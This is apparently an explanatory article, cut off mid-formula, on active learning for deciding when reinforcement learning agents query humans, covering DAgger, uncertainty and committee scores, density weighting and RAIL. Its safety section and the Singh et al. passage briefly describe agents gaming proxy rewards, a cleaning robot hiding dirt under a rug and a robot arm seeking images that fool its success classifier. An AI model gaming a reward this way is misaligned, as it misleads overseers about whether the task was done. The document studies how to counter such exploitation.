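# Active learning for deciding when a reinforcement learning agent asks a human

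## What must an agent decide before it asks a human?

In active learning, a branch of machine learning, the program chooses which examples a person will label. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the examples are situations it runs into while acting, and there are usually far more than anyone can comment on.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a program that learns to steer a kart in the video game Super Tux Kart, on a track where the kart can fall off at any point. The program reads the current picture and sets the steering five times a second. A lap produces about 1,000 pictures, and for each one a human expert supplied the correct joystick position, a number between −1 and 1. Twenty laps therefore required about 20,000 answers, even though the program only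 had to steer, on one track and at a fixed speed.

Labelling is harder to keep up with on real roads, because cars record new data faster than people can annotate it. Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*, describe a system at the chipmaker NVIDIA that chooses which images to label from 2 million that cars had recorded on the road. Their network detects pedestrians and traffic lights but doesn't drive. *The Why, When, and How to Use Active Learning* (2024), another study of driving data, starts from the same problem.

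An agent, meaning a program that acts, has to be selective about its queries. A query is one request to a human for input about a state, an action or a piece of behaviour. Before making one, the agent has to decide what kind of answer to request, which moment to ask about, and whether to ask immediately or store the moment and compare it with others. It also needs some reason to expect that it will learn from the answer.

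### The basic terms

A state is the agent's situation at one time step, and an action is what the agent does in that state. For the kart, the state is the picture on the screen and the action is a steering angle. The policy, written π, is the rule that turns states into actions (or into probabilities of actions), and training changes this rule. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the step. A designer might give the kart one point for each stretch of track and take away ten for a fall.

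A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in a run. Its return is the sum of the rewards along it, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) presents these ideas in the standard framework, the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.

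One more term matters a good deal for asking questions. The state distribution is how often each state comes up when the agent follows a given policy. Over a run of T steps it is the average

d_π(s) = (1/T) · [P(s₁ = s) + P(s₂ = s) + … + P(s_T = s)],

where each P is the probability of being in state s at that step under policy π. A good driver's distribution is nearly all middle of the track. A beginner's has a lot of edge in it. When training alters the policy, the distribution shifts too, whereas a set of photographs stays the same whatever a classifier makes of it.

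### What a human answer teaches

The most direct answer a human can give is the right action for a given state, which the agent adds to the examples it copies. Each answer teaches the agent a lot, but the human has to be able to do the task, and a policy that learns only from demonstrations can't perform better than them, as the survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) points out.

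In a takeover, the human grabs the controls when something goes wrong, drives for a while and hands them back. This gives the agent human actions to learn from, but if it trains only on those, it learns how to recover from trouble and not how to avoid it. One remedy the survey describes is to keep the agent's own driving as well and train on equal numbers of samples from both. Other researchers discard the human's actions, keep only the fact that the human stepped in, and train the agent to make interventions rarer. A clumsy correction then does little harm.

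A reward label rates how well the agent did. Giving one takes much less skill than demonstrating the task, since someone who could never keep the kart on the track can still see that it fell off. But the label doesn't show what the agent should have done instead, so the agent has to find out by more trial and error, which can be slow and dangerous on a physical robot.

With a preference, the human watches two clips and picks the better one. Kaufmann and colleagues find that people give comparisons more consistently than scores, though each comparison carries little information, and a model that learns from them may credit the wrong feature of the behaviour. The usual way to get from preferences to a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

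P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the returns of the two clips. Training adjusts the reward function until the recorded choices come out as likely as possible. If the returns differ by 2, the model expects the human to pick the better clip about 88% of the time; if they are equal, it expects a coin toss.

These answers are used in two kinds of training. In reinforcement learning with human input, the agent still maximises a reward, and the human either supplies that reward or gives advice to supplement an existing one. The agent may end up better than its teacher. Interactive imitation learning, in its basic form, has no reward. The agent learns to copy the human, whose actions serve as labels, and the human stays available while the agent practises. Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2012) make the same distinction in *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to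 I.I.D. Active Learning*.

Most experiments on choosing queries use imitation learning, probably because it is easier to study. A state paired with the right action is an ordinary labelled example, so decades of methods for classifiers apply with modest changes. Judah and colleagues proved that the savings in labels also carry over in at least one imitation scheme, provided that the learner can draw candidate states by running its own policy in a simulator. Answers about rewards act less directly, by changing a model of the reward, which changes the policy, which in turn changes the states the agent meets next. Kaufmann and colleagues stress that such an agent both influences its data and decides which of it to label, and they report that choosing queries at random has sometimes performed about as well as more sophisticated rules. Results from imitation are therefore only weak evidence of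 how much an agent that learns from rewards would gain by choosing its queries.

### DAgger, which asks about everything

DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the best-known algorithm in interactive imitation learning, doesn't choose its questions. Ross and colleagues designed it to fix a flaw in plain imitation. A policy that learns to drive from an expert's laps is trained only on states the expert visited. Once it drives by itself, one small error takes it somewhere the expert never went, where it is more likely to err again. If the policy errs with probability ε per step on the expert's states, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps of its own. For a lap of 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that worst case is a mistake at every step, compared with one in the whole lap if errors didn't compound. DAgger also starts with a policy that copies the expert's trajectories.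 It then lets that policy drive, asks the expert for the right action in every state the policy visited, adds the answers to the training data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats. The agent is therefore trained on the states it actually meets. This lowers the upper bound on the extra cost to roughly uTε, where ε is now the error on those states and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. The improvement is large when mistakes are recoverable, but when one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u may be as large as T, and the bound is then no better than plain imitation's.

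On the kart track, plain imitation learning didn't improve with more data because the expert's laps were all similar. DAgger collected one lap of labels per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off the track.

That is about 15,000 human answers, one for every state the kart passed through. For a second game, Super Mario Bros., Ross and colleagues collected 5,000 labels a round for 20 rounds, using a planning program that could read the game's internal state as the expert. According to the 2025 survey, DAgger's expert was usually another algorithm, because relabelling every sample is too much work for a person, at least in robotics. *RoboCopilot* (2025), which describes a system for teaching robot arms, adds that people find it hard to say afterwards what the robot should have done in a manipulation task, and the system's designers let the human take over instead.

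Many of those 15,000 answers must have been nearly useless, because most laps look alike for most of their length, and another label on a stretch the policy already handles changes very little.

### Where the candidates come from

To skip worthless questions, an agent needs candidate questions to choose from. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) sorts active learning into three settings by how the learner gets these candidates.

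In query synthesis, the learner constructs the example itself. The kart program could render a picture of the kart sideways at the edge of the track and ask what to do, even if the kart had never been there. This freedom is a problem when a person has to answer. Settles recounts that Baum and Lang tried to train a handwriting recogniser this way in 1992, and many of the images the learner generated were hybrid characters that meant nothing to a human reader. Synthesis worked much better when the answer came from an experiment. A "robot scientist" that designed its own tests on yeast cut the cost a hundredfold compared with random experiments.

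In stream-based selection, the agent decides whether to ask about each state as it arrives. A simple version computes an acquisition score, which estimates how useful a human answer about the state would be, and asks whenever the score passes a threshold. This method needs almost no memory, and every question is about a state the agent actually encountered. But the agent can't know whether a better question is coming, and it can't go back to a state it has let pass, as Reichhuber and Tomforde (2022) point out in *Active Reinforcement Learning*.

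Pool-based selection stores the unlabelled states first and compares them afterwards. Reichhuber and Tomforde describe it as a cycle:

1. Train a model on the examples that already have labels.
2. Use a selection rule to pick the next queries from the pool.
3. Put them to the human.
4. Update the model with the answers.
5. Stop if some condition holds, and otherwise go round again.

The NVIDIA system works this way. For the kart, it would mean saving the frames from a few laps and asking about, say, the fifty most useful. Comparing frames improves the questions, but by the time the agent asks them, the kart has left the track. A human can then supply the right action for next time but can no longer take the wheel. An agent that needs rescuing has to decide whether to ask as each frame arrives.

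### Why choosing can help so much

The standard demonstration is a problem with one unknown number. Suppose correct steering depended only on the kart's position x across the track, from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right. The human steers right when x is below a threshold θ and left when x is above it. The agent has to find θ.

If the agent asks for labels at random positions, it learns only that the threshold θ lies between the rightmost "steer right" and the leftmost "steer left". With n random labels that gap is typically about 1/n wide, so an error rate of ε takes on the order of 1/ε labels. Nearly all of these labels are for positions far from θ, where the agent could already have inferred the answer. Suppose instead that the agent collects the same positions without labels, sorts them, and asks about the middle one. The answer tells it the labels for half of the positions, and it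 then asks about the middle of the remaining half, and so on. This binary search takes about log₂(1/ε) labels. For an error rate of one in a thousand, the agent needs about ten labels instead of roughly a thousand, and it can infer the rest. The number of labels that suffice for a given accuracy is called the label complexity, and in this example choosing which positions to ask about reduces it exponentially.

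Settles calls this a toy example, and the result does not generalise very well. Linear classifiers with more than one input can still need on the order of 1/ε labels in the worst case, which is no saving. His practical examples show more modest gains. On 400 artificial points in two groups, a classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen points reached 70% accuracy, and one trained on 30 points near its decision boundary reached 90%. On a task of telling baseball posts from hockey posts, 30 labels gave 73% accuracy when the posts were chosen at random and 81% when active learning chose them. He also cites studies in which active learning needed more labels than random sampling, or did much worse when it picked its queries in batches, and he suspects that failures are less likely to be published.

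### Doubt that an answer can remove

Binary search also assumes that the human always answers correctly. One wrong label early on sends the search permanently into the wrong half. Human answers vary, and some of that variation isn't a mistake.

Before it asks, an agent must decide whether more answers would reduce its uncertainty. If a pillar stands in the middle of a track, a driver can pass it on either side, and an expert may go left about half the time. However many times the agent asks, it still won't be able to predict the next answer. The agent is also unsure at a bend it has never seen, but a handful of answers will fix that. Uncertainty that more data removes, as at the bend, is called epistemic, while the noise that remains at the pillar is called aleatoric. Active learning should direct its questions at epistemic uncertainty, because an agent that asks wherever its prediction is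 least certain will keep asking about the pillar, where answers don't help.

Robots often face choices like the kart's, where steering left or right avoids the stone pillar but averaging the two hits it. According to the 2025 survey, an object often allows several valid grasps, and a policy that averages over the demonstrations may produce a movement that matches none of them.

Researchers often tell the two kinds apart by training a committee of several models of the same task and checking where they disagree. With enough data on the pillar, the members all predict the same even split there, but their predictions differ on the new bend. The distinction also matters for preferences, since the Bradley–Terry model gives nearly even odds for two clips of nearly equal quality, however well the agent has learned the reward. Noise can still be useful. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that the rate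 at which people contradict themselves about a pair of clips shows how close the two are, which perfectly consistent answers would hide.

### Why AI safety researchers took it up

AI safety researchers came to this problem because supervision takes so much human time. The owner of a cleaning robot might need hours to check its work properly, and nobody will do that for every practice run. Training therefore uses signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, but a robot can score well on that signal by pushing the dirt under the rug.

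One response was semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a setting that Kaufmann and colleagues trace to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in 2016. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of time steps or episodes but is judged on the reward from all of them. In the active version, it can request the reward where that would help most. The obvious baseline discards the unlabelled episodes and runs an ordinary algorithm on the rest, which is very slow. The hope is to learn almost as fast as if every episode had a label, because the unlabelled episodes still show how the environment behaves, and because the agent can learn which easily observed signs predict the true reward and when they stop predicting it. A suggested first test was an Atari game in which the agent can request its true reward only a few times and must learn to read the score off the screen. The name has gone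 somewhat out of use, and Kaufmann and colleagues count the idea as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, an essay by Christiano, explains why it is so hard to reduce the amount of human feedback that training needs. A set of labelled photographs can train any number of classifiers, but feedback on behaviour is harder to reuse. If people score one question-answering system's answers, the scores are of limited use for another system that gives different answers. The first system also needs new scores as it improves, because its answers change. Christiano wanted to reduce the feedback needed partly because he thought that training methods with more human involvement were generally preferable for keeping AI under control, and needing less feedback would help them compete with methods that involve people less. The amount of feedback required was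 also already hindering experiments on those methods. Active learning is one of three remedies he lists, along with training a second model to predict the human's ratings and making better use of unlabelled data.

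## How does pool-based selection rank the states it could ask about?

Many reinforcement learning agents already have a pool in their replay buffer, a store of past states, actions and rewards that they train on repeatedly. The agent could ask about any state in it. After four or five laps, the kart's buffer would hold several thousand pictures. How to fill a pool well is a separate problem, so we take the buffer as it is for now.

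In each round, the agent computes an acquisition score for every unlabelled state in the buffer and sends the top one, or the top fifty, to the human. After retraining, it has to score the remaining states again, because one answer changes the predictions for similar states. Once the agent has learned how to take a hairpin, other pictures of the same hairpin are no longer worth asking about. If the pool is too large to score in full, the agent can score a random part of it. Selection is usually greedy, meaning the agent picks the states with the highest current scores and doesn't plan a sequence of questions.

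Ideally, each state's score would be how much the human's answer would improve the model. Settles describes a method that comes close. For each candidate and each possible answer, the program retrains the model as if the human had given that answer and estimates the error that would remain across the pool. It then picks the candidate with the lowest expected error. With 1,000 pictures and three steering actions, this takes 3,000 retrainings before the first question. A related method, expected gradient length, takes less computation and estimates how far an answer would move the model's parameters. Most scores in use take even less computation and measure a proxy for usefulness, such as uncertainty or novelty.

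### Uncertainty in one model

Suppose the model gives each action a in state s a probability p(a|s). The most common score is the entropy of these probabilities, in bits:

H(s) = −Σₐ p(a|s) · log₂ p(a|s).

The entropy of the action probabilities p(a|s) is zero when the model is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely. Least confidence uses only the most likely action and scores the state as 1 − max p(a|s). The margin is the difference in probability between the two most likely actions, p(best|s) − p(second best|s), and the agent asks where this difference is smallest.

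All three scores rank the states identically when there are two actions, but they can disagree when there are three. Suppose the kart can steer left, straight or right, and the model gives these actions probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 at a hairpin and 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 at a chicane. The entropy is 1.23 bits at the hairpin and 1.50 bits at the chicane, so an agent that uses entropy asks about the chicane. The margins are 0.05 and 0.25, so an agent that uses margins asks about the hairpin. Least confidence gives a tie because the most likely action has a probability of 0.50 in both states.

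An agent that uses any of these scores will keep asking about the stone pillar, where the expert goes left half the time. A model can avoid this by tracking how much evidence it has as well as what the evidence supports. Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning*, trained a robot on judgements decoded from a person's brain signals. For each action, their network outputs an amount of evidence that the action is good, g, and an amount that it is bad, b, and the robot's confidence is (g + b) / (g + b + 2). The entropy is one bit both with ten units of evidence on each side and with none, but the confidence is 0.91 in the first case and zero in the second. Their robot asks while it acts, whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, rather than choosing states from a pool.

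### Disagreement in a committee

The more usual remedy is a committee. Its members start from different random parameters or see different samples of the data, so that they differ wherever the labels leave room to. Each member votes for an action. If V(a) of the C members vote for action a, the vote entropy is

VE(s) = −Σₐ (V(a)/C) · log₂ (V(a)/C).

There is no agreed size for a committee, according to Settles, but two or three members have worked well in practice.

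Counting votes ignores how strongly each member prefers its action. At the pillar, some members may put the probability of left at 51% and others at 49%, and the votes then split as if the committee were deeply divided. Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues make this point about agents that learn values in *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration*. A value Q(s, a) is the return the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. Suppose two models value two actions at (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one state, and at (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5) in another. The votes split 1–1 in both states, but which model is right matters much only in the first, where each model's values differ by 1 rather than 0.1.

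Chen and colleagues therefore turn each model's values into probabilities π₁, …, π_K (with a softmax, which gives higher-valued actions exponentially more weight) and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(s) = H(average of the π_k) − average of the H(π_k).

This subtracts the uncertainty that the members share from the total uncertainty, leaving their disagreement. The result is about 0.16 bits for the state with the large gaps and 0.002 bits for the one with the small gaps. It is close to zero at the pillar, since the members all predict even odds.

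Another score for agents that learn values is the variance of the estimates across the committee,

Var(s) = (1/K) · Σ_k [Q_k(s, a*) − Q̄(s, a*)]²,

where a* is the action the agent would take and Q̄ is the members' average. Chen and colleagues also compute a variance without a committee. They use a "noisy network", in which the weights of the last layer are random quantities with learned means and variances, so that a single network yields a spread of values. Its size depends on the reward scale: multiply every reward by ten and the variance grows a hundredfold. That is harmless when the agent only ranks states within one pool, but it makes a fixed threshold hard to carry from one task to another.

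### Four states and five votes

Suppose a committee of five votes on whether to steer left or right in each of four states from the buffer. A state's visit share is the fraction of time the agent spends in it.

| State | Votes | Visit share | Vote entropy (bits) | Share × entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3–2 | 0.02 | 0.971 | 0.019 |
| B | 4–1 | 0.30 | 0.722 | 0.217 |
| C | 5–0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
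| D | 3–2 | 0.08 | 0.971 | 0.078 |

Vote entropy gives A and D the same score, although the agent is in D four times as often. It ranks both above B, where one committee member in five disagrees with the rest but the agent spends almost a third of its time. Density weighting multiplies the disagreement by the share of visits, which puts B first, with nearly three times D's score. The agent asks about B and retrains. If the committee then agrees on B, B's score drops to zero and D is next. The agent never asks about C, however often it visits, because the committee already agrees there.

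RAIL-DW, an imitation algorithm by Judah and colleagues, uses density weighting. The general form that Settles gives is

score(s) = u(s) · (average similarity of s to the states in the pool)^β,

where u(s) is any uncertainty score and β sets how much density counts. The aim is to avoid outliers, odd states that the model finds confusing because nothing else resembles them. An answer about an outlier helps with the outlier and little else. If the visit share takes the place of similarity in the example, β = 0 gives back plain disagreement and β = 1 gives the last column of the table. B overtakes D once β passes about 0.22, so even a mild preference for common states is enough to change the question.

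The weighting treats mistakes as about equally harmful wherever they happen. If A is the one place where the kart can fall into a ravine, a visit share of 0.02 badly understates its importance. The shares also change when the policy changes.

### Distance from what the human has already labelled

Committee members can also agree and all be wrong, particularly in a region where none of them has seen a label. A distance score doesn't consult the model's predictions at all. In its simplest form it is the distance from a state to the nearest labelled one,

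D(s) = min over labelled states sᵢ of ‖s − sᵢ‖.

Pool-based selection can rank states using the discrepancy between the labelled and unlabelled data. This directs questions to the parts of the pool that the human has not covered.

Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, use a score of this kind to train simulated robots that practise varied movements without any reward. A labeller looks at short stretches of behaviour, usually 20 states long, and marks each one good, neutral or bad. The agent rates any new state by its distance to the labelled ones (in a representation that it learns as it practises), and uses the rating to steer its exploration. This fails if large regions have no labels nearby. The agent therefore draws candidate stretches from its replay buffer and scores each state in them as

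log(1 + average distance to the k nearest labelled states).

It adds up the scores over each stretch and asks about the stretches with the highest totals.

Luan and colleagues compared this rule with random choice and with an uncertainty score, the entropy of the predicted good, neutral or bad rating. The robot was a four-legged "ant" that had to avoid holes, keep to the north, or stay within a range. They measured the number of safe unit squares it visited minus the number of unsafe ones, averaged over five runs.

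| Task | Distance | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid holes | 1,149 | 1,034 | 634 |
| Keep north | 1,333 | 1,059 | 1,258 |
| Stay in range | 330 | −80 | 41 |

Selecting states by distance worked best on all three tasks. Selecting by uncertainty did worse than random choice on two of them, though the runs varied so much (a standard deviation of 303 around that −80) that the ranking of those two methods isn't reliable. Luan and colleagues argue that selecting by uncertainty refines the borders the agent already knows between good and bad regions and neglects the ones it has yet to explore. With only 40 labels for the whole run, exploration matters more than refining known borders.

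Raw coordinates are a poor measure of how alike two states are, since a standing robot and a fallen one may differ in only a few joint angles. Luan and colleagues give this as their reason for rating states in a learned representation, yet they choose queries by distance in the raw state. They also tried choosing queries by distance in the learned representation. This did worse than their own rule on the holes task, scoring 951, perhaps because the representation is still crude early in training, when the agent needs labels most. It did slightly better on the range task, scoring 344, although they state that their rule beat every alternative.

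A program gave the labels in these comparisons. In a separate test on the range task, people gave the 40 labels in each of five runs, and the result was almost the same (361, compared with 362 for the program).

### Why a batch needs variety

An agent that asks one question per round uses each answer to choose the next question. But retraining a network after every answer is slow and keeps the human waiting, so agents often ask in batches. They score every state in a batch before getting any of that batch's answers.

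The kart takes five pictures a second. If it spends four seconds in a hairpin where the committee disagrees, twenty nearly identical pictures all rank at the top. A batch of fifty might then cover only two or three places on the track, even though one or two answers about each place would be enough. Density weighting can make this worse because it favours states that have many near-copies in the pool.

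To avoid filling a batch with similar states, the algorithm can pick one state at a time and treat each pick as already labelled. Nearby states then get a lower distance score because they are close to the labelled set, so the next pick comes from somewhere else. Core-Set, a method from image classification, works roughly this way. The distance can also be multiplied by an uncertainty score, so that the batch is both varied and worth asking about.

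When the human compares two clips, similarity causes trouble inside a single question as well. El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, taught a controller how to bring three masses joined by springs to rest. Their method is model predictive control, which plans a few steps ahead at every moment, and not reinforcement learning, but it learns its objective from pairwise preferences in much the same way. If P is the predicted probability that the human prefers one trajectory of a pair, the uncertainty is

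U = 0.5 − |P − 0.5|.

As in the Bradley–Terry model, P is close to 0.5 for two nearly identical trajectories, so an agent that ranks pairs by uncertainty alone would keep showing people trajectories they can't tell apart. El Hasnaouy and colleagues multiply U by the sum of two distances, one from the pair to the nearest labelled pair and one between the pair's two trajectories.

One experiment started with 20 labelled pairs of trajectories and used active learning to choose 20 more from a pool of 280. The labels came from a formula, standing in for a human, that favoured whichever trajectory settled faster. The resulting controller was about as good as one trained on all 300 pairs, with the formula favouring it from 101 of 200 starting positions. It also did better than a controller trained with 20 randomly chosen extra pairs. In every round, however, the program trained two versions of the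 controller and kept the one that performed better in simulation. With a real person, that choice would have taken further comparisons, so the count of 40 is a little low.

They asked about one pair per round, so the experiment didn't test variety within a batch. With larger batches, their algorithm would take the top few pairs by score. It could still pick several near-copies at once, because the score measures distance only to pairs that already have labels. The same is true of COLLIE.

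### Agents that also learn from reward

In Chen and colleagues' Active DQN, the agent learns from a reward and can also ask an expert what to do. (DQN, or deep Q-network, is a standard algorithm that learns the values Q(s, a) with a neural network.) The agent asks when its uncertainty in the current state ranks high enough against its uncertainty over a window of recent states, so the method is not quite pool-based. Because the threshold comes from a ranking, it adjusts as the agent learns and doesn't depend on the reward scale.

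Each query returned five consecutive expert actions, and the budget ranged from 100 to 3,000 actions, depending on the task. The experts were deliberately imperfect, partly trained programs. The table gives the median number of steps the agent took to solve each task over 20 runs, for a version with a committee of ten and for one with a noisy network. In the random condition, the agent asked with a fixed probability at every step.

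| Task | Version | No expert | Random | By uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | Committee | 8,000 | 7,500 | 7,000 |
| | Noisy network | 13,000 | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Swing up a jointed arm | Committee | 57,000 | 31,000 | 25,000 |
| | Noisy network | 114,000 | 55,000 | 8,000 |
| Drive a weak car uphill | Committee | 210,000 | 100,000 | 85,000 |
| | Noisy network | 190,000 | 170,000 | 230,000 |
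| Land a spacecraft | Committee | 260,000 | 217,500 | 205,000 |
| | Noisy network | 355,000 | 160,000 | 47,500 |

With the committee, choosing by uncertainty beat random asking on all four tasks, but only by 6 to 19%. On every task except the pole, this gain was much smaller than the gain from having an expert to ask. The noisy network reduced the number of steps much more on the arm and the spacecraft, but on the car it was slower than both random asking and having no expert. Asking at every step until the budget ran out was a poor strategy. The committee version took 310,000 steps to land the spacecraft that way, more than it needed with no help.

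Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a real pool, though a small one. After each episode their agent ranks the state–action pairs it has just been through and asks a group of trainers whether the top few actions were right or wrong. It scores each pair by how unsure it is that the action was the best one available, combining the value estimates with earlier feedback. Ordinary entropy doesn't suit this question. With four actions, an agent that knows nothing gives each a 25% chance of being best, but the entropy of a yes-or-no question peaks at 50%. They therefore rescale the probability p first,

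p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)/(N − 1)),

where N is the number of actions, and take the entropy of p′. For N = 4 and p = 0.25, p′ is 0.5 and the score is at its maximum.

The four simulated trainers gave correct feedback 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. The agent estimates each trainer's reliability as it goes and weights their feedback accordingly. A trainer who is correct only 30% of the time is still informative, because the agent can learn that an action this trainer calls right is probably wrong.

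In their most realistic task, the agent decided when to give insulin, and how much, to control the blood glucose of a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the simulator as a substitute for some preclinical trials. Over 2,000 training episodes, the simulated child's glucose was in the healthy range 36.7% of the time without feedback, 49.5% with feedback on randomly chosen actions and 54.4% with feedback on the most uncertain ones. For the adolescent the figures were 45.7%, 69.6% and 75.6%, and for the adult 60.6%, 80.4% and 88.6%. As with Active DQN, most of the improvement came from having feedback, and getting it on the most uncertain actions instead of random ones added another 5 to 8 percentage points.

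On small grid games, the benefit of ranking over random choice depended on the layout. In a taxi game with many good routes, the two scored almost the same on a measure of learning speed (209.75 for ranking, 209.19 for random choice). On the frozen-lake maps that forced the agent through narrow gates, ranking's advantage grew from less than 1% on the easiest to 38% on the hardest. Erskine and colleagues suggest that where many actions are acceptable, the agent is unsure which is best but the answer hardly matters. The learner was a simple table of values, so it isn't clear how far this applies to neural networks.

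### Asking about apparent successes

Uncertainty is the wrong criterion for ranking states when the human's answers define the reward and the agent can exploit mistakes in it. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a robot arm to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book on a shelf. The user supplied 80 pictures of success for each task. A classifier learned to estimate the probability that a camera image shows success, and the reward was the logarithm of that probability.

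Singh and colleagues' robot then looks for images that the classifier rates highly, whether or not they show a success. If an odd arm position fools the classifier, reinforcement learning will tend to find it and return to it. At fixed intervals, the robot therefore picks the state with the highest estimated probability of success from those it has seen since its last query, and asks the user whether that state is a success.

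Ranking states by their estimated chance of success puts false positives near the top, because a false positive is a failure that the classifier rates as a success. Ranking by entropy can miss them. A state with an estimated 99% chance of success has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the agent would instead ask about states near 50%, most of which are ordinary failures that the robot has no reason to seek out. Singh and colleagues, who rank by estimated success, also tried entropy and report that the results were not very good. Their rule misses real successes that the classifier rates as hopeless, since these never reach the top of the list. That seems a reasonable trade, because a missed success slows the robot down but doesn't draw it towards the wrong behaviour.

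The robot made 25 queries for the mug, 50 for the cloth and 75 for the book, over one and a half to four hours of practice per task. With a classifier trained once and never corrected, it failed every trial of all three tasks. With the queries, it succeeded in 60% of trials with the mug, 100% with the cloth and none with the book. The best version combined the queries with VICE, an earlier method that treats every state the robot visits as an example of failure, and it succeeded in all ten trials of each task. VICE alone succeeded in none of the mug trials, 100% of the cloth trials and 60% of the book trials. In the combined version, only a "yes" adds information, because every visited state already counts as a failure. Each "yes" gives the classifier an example of success that the robot reached by itself. The queries clearly helped, but these trials compare asking with not asking, so they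 don't separate the value of the ranking from the value of the answers.

### Does ranking beat random choice?

Random selection is a reasonably good rule. It draws states from the replay buffer in proportion to how often the agent visits them, and a random batch is usually varied. Its main fault is that it wastes questions on states the agent has already mastered. In the four-state example, 60% of its questions would be about C, so an agent that simply skipped C would need only 40% as many. In general, ranking can save more questions when the agent has already mastered more of the pool.

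The doubts go back to early work on learning from preferences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues had people compare pairs of clips, and chose the pairs for which predictions from a committee of reward models differed most. After comparing this rule with choosing pairs at random, they concluded that it had made performance worse on some tasks. Chance could not easily have hidden a benefit, because the experiments used about a thousand queries even in simulation, as Singh and colleagues note.

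Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, ran a more systematic comparison, though in supervised classification, not reinforcement learning. Their classifiers learned to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. Each started with 30 labelled comments and added 50 in each of ten rounds. They compared random choice with four acquisition scores: entropy, a measure of disagreement called BALD, and two that spread the batch out, Core-Set and BADGE. They tested four language models and three sources of labels (one human, two AI), with ten runs of each.

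All four scores stayed within 0.04 of random choice on the area under the learning curve, which runs from 0 to 1, and none was reliably better. Entropy came closest, with the highest area in 11 of the 12 combinations, but its lead was very small (0.658 against 0.647 with human labels). The two methods designed for variety did no better than a random batch.

The result may not carry over to agents because agents, unlike classifiers, alter their own pool. It may not hold for classifiers in general either, because Hakimi and colleagues had filtered out most of the easy cases before ranking comments by acquisition score. They had used a language model to remove every comment that wasn't about immigration, which cut the pool from 278,000 comments to 26,000, and they drew the comments for human labelling from those.

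## Where does the pool of states come from?

Hakimi and colleagues could fill a pool without asking a person anything because TikTok comments exist before anyone labels them. A kart's states don't exist until somebody drives it, so the pool's contents depend on the driver.

An agent that imitates an expert mainly needs to know what to do in the states the expert would pass through, so the ideal pool is a sample from the expert's state distribution. Methods for choosing queries usually assume that such a sample is easy to get and that only labels take effort. Judah and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in imitation learning. To find out where the expert's kart would be at step 500, the agent has to ask for the expert's action 499 times, once for each earlier step. Reaching a random state in a 1,000-step lap therefore takes about 500 answers on average, before the agent has asked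 about that state. Recorded laps don't help, because every state in them already comes with the expert's action.

### Running the learner's own policy

The solution in the 2012 paper is an algorithm called RAIL (Reduction-based Active Imitation Learning). It fills the pool with states that the learner's own policy reaches in a simulator, which costs the expert nothing. If a run lasts T steps, RAIL works like this:

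1. Start with any policy, however bad.
2. Run the current policy in the simulator and collect the states it visits.
3. Let an active learner pick states from this pool and ask the expert about them, until it has a new policy that disagrees with the expert on at most a fraction ε of the states the old policy visits.
4. Make the new policy the current one and return to step 2, for T rounds in all.

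The active learner in step 3 can be any method that works for ordinary classification.

A learner can improve by training on the expert's actions in states its earlier policies visited, even if the first policy drives straight into a wall and the second learns what an expert would do there. This works because all policies start from the same place. After one round, the new policy mostly takes the expert's action on the starting line, so its second state is mostly one the expert would reach too. The next round then gets the second action right, and agreement with the expert spreads along the track one step per round.

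In the proof, A_t is the probability that the policy from round t agrees with the expert on all of the first t actions of an expert's run. If the average error over T steps is ε, the errors at the individual steps add up to at most εT, so A₁ is at least 1 − εT even if all the error falls on the first step.

For the later rounds, take the expert's runs on which the old policy agrees with the first t actions. Up to that point they look exactly like the old policy's own runs, so the new policy has trained on states of this kind. The probability that a run is one of these and the new policy still errs somewhere in its first t + 1 states is at most εT. Each round therefore loses at most that much:

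A_{t+1} ≥ A_t − εT, and after T rounds A_T ≥ 1 − εT².

If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, a run of T steps earns at most T. The final policy departs from the expert on at most a fraction εT² of runs, and in the worst case it loses the full T on each of those. Its regret, the expert's expected return minus its own, is therefore at most εT² · T = εT³.

Passive imitation, which trains on the expert's own runs, has the T²ε worst case described earlier, so RAIL's guarantee is worse by a factor of T. To guarantee that the kart loses no more than one point out of 1,000 on a 1,000-step lap, passive imitation needs an error rate of one in a million, and RAIL needs one in a billion.

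### Counting the answers

RAIL can still come out ahead, because extra accuracy costs an active learner very little. In favourable problems, such as the search for a steering threshold, it needs on the order of log(1/ε) labels instead of 1/ε. To guarantee a regret of at most r, passive imitation needs an error rate of r/T², and each independent state from the expert's runs can cost T answers. RAIL needs an error rate of r/T³ in each of its T rounds. The totals are

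passive: T · O(T²/r) = O(T³/r),

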